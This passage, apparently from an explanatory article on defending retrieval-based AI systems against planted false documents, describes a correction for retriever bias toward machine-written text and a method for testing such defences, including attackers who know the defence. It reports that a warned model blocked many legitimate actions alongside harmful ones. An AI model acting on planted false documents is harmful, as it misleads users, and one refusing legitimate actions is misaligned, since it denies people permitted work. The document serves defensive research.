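In a two-dimensional example, a question has the vector (1, 1), a human-written passage has (2, 1) and its machine-written version has (2, 3). The retriever scores the human passage 3 and the machine version 5. If n is (0, 1), removing each passage's component along n turns both into (2, 0). Both then score 2, so the machine version loses its advantage.

In tests with five retrievers, this correction left between 10% and 67% of the average bias, depending on the retriever. Huang and colleagues always took the pairs from datasets other than the one they were testing on, so the correction doesn't need examples from the collection it is meant for. It also reduced the bias in 23 of 25 cases with text by another model, Qwen3-32B. But the direction it removes overlaps with the one that separates relevant passages from irrelevant ones, so anyone who uses it should check that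 the retriever still finds the right documents.

Neither correction detects falsehoods, and Huang and colleagues tested them only on rewrites that keep the meaning of the original. The corrections would remove the advantage a false document gets from being machine-written, but they would also help a human-written falsehood that competes with a true machine-written page.

### How to test a defence

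A good test starts with four matched documents for each question: a true one and a false one written by a person, and a true one and a false one written by a model. If a defence stops only the model's false documents, its treatment of the true documents shows whether it is reacting to style. The test should also count the answers that repeat the planted claim, since a defence that replaces a false answer with "I don't know" helps without raising the exact-match score.

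Testers should also vary the number of false documents. One per question tests resistance to an isolated lie, while using as many as the answering model is given to read tests what happens when false documents could fill its entire input. Some of them should make the same false claim in different words and on different websites, because defences that rely on agreement between documents are weakest against these. Testers should also include documents written by someone who knows how the defence works and is trying to evade it.

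A test without any false documents is just as important, because most questions probably never meet one. Suppose a defence prevents G wrong answers per 100 questions with false documents and loses L correct answers per 100 questions without them. If preventing a wrong answer is worth w times as much as keeping a correct one, the defence is worth using when the share p of questions with false documents satisfies

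$$p>\frac{L}{L+wG}$$

The same calculation works for actions. Warning Gemini-3.6-Flash prevented 22 harmful actions per 100 false notices, but it also prevented 41 legitimate actions per 100 genuine notices. If a harmful action is as bad as a lost legitimate one, the warning is worth using only when more than 65% of notices are false. If one harmful action is as bad as losing 100 legitimate ones, as it might be for large payments, the threshold falls to about 1.8%.
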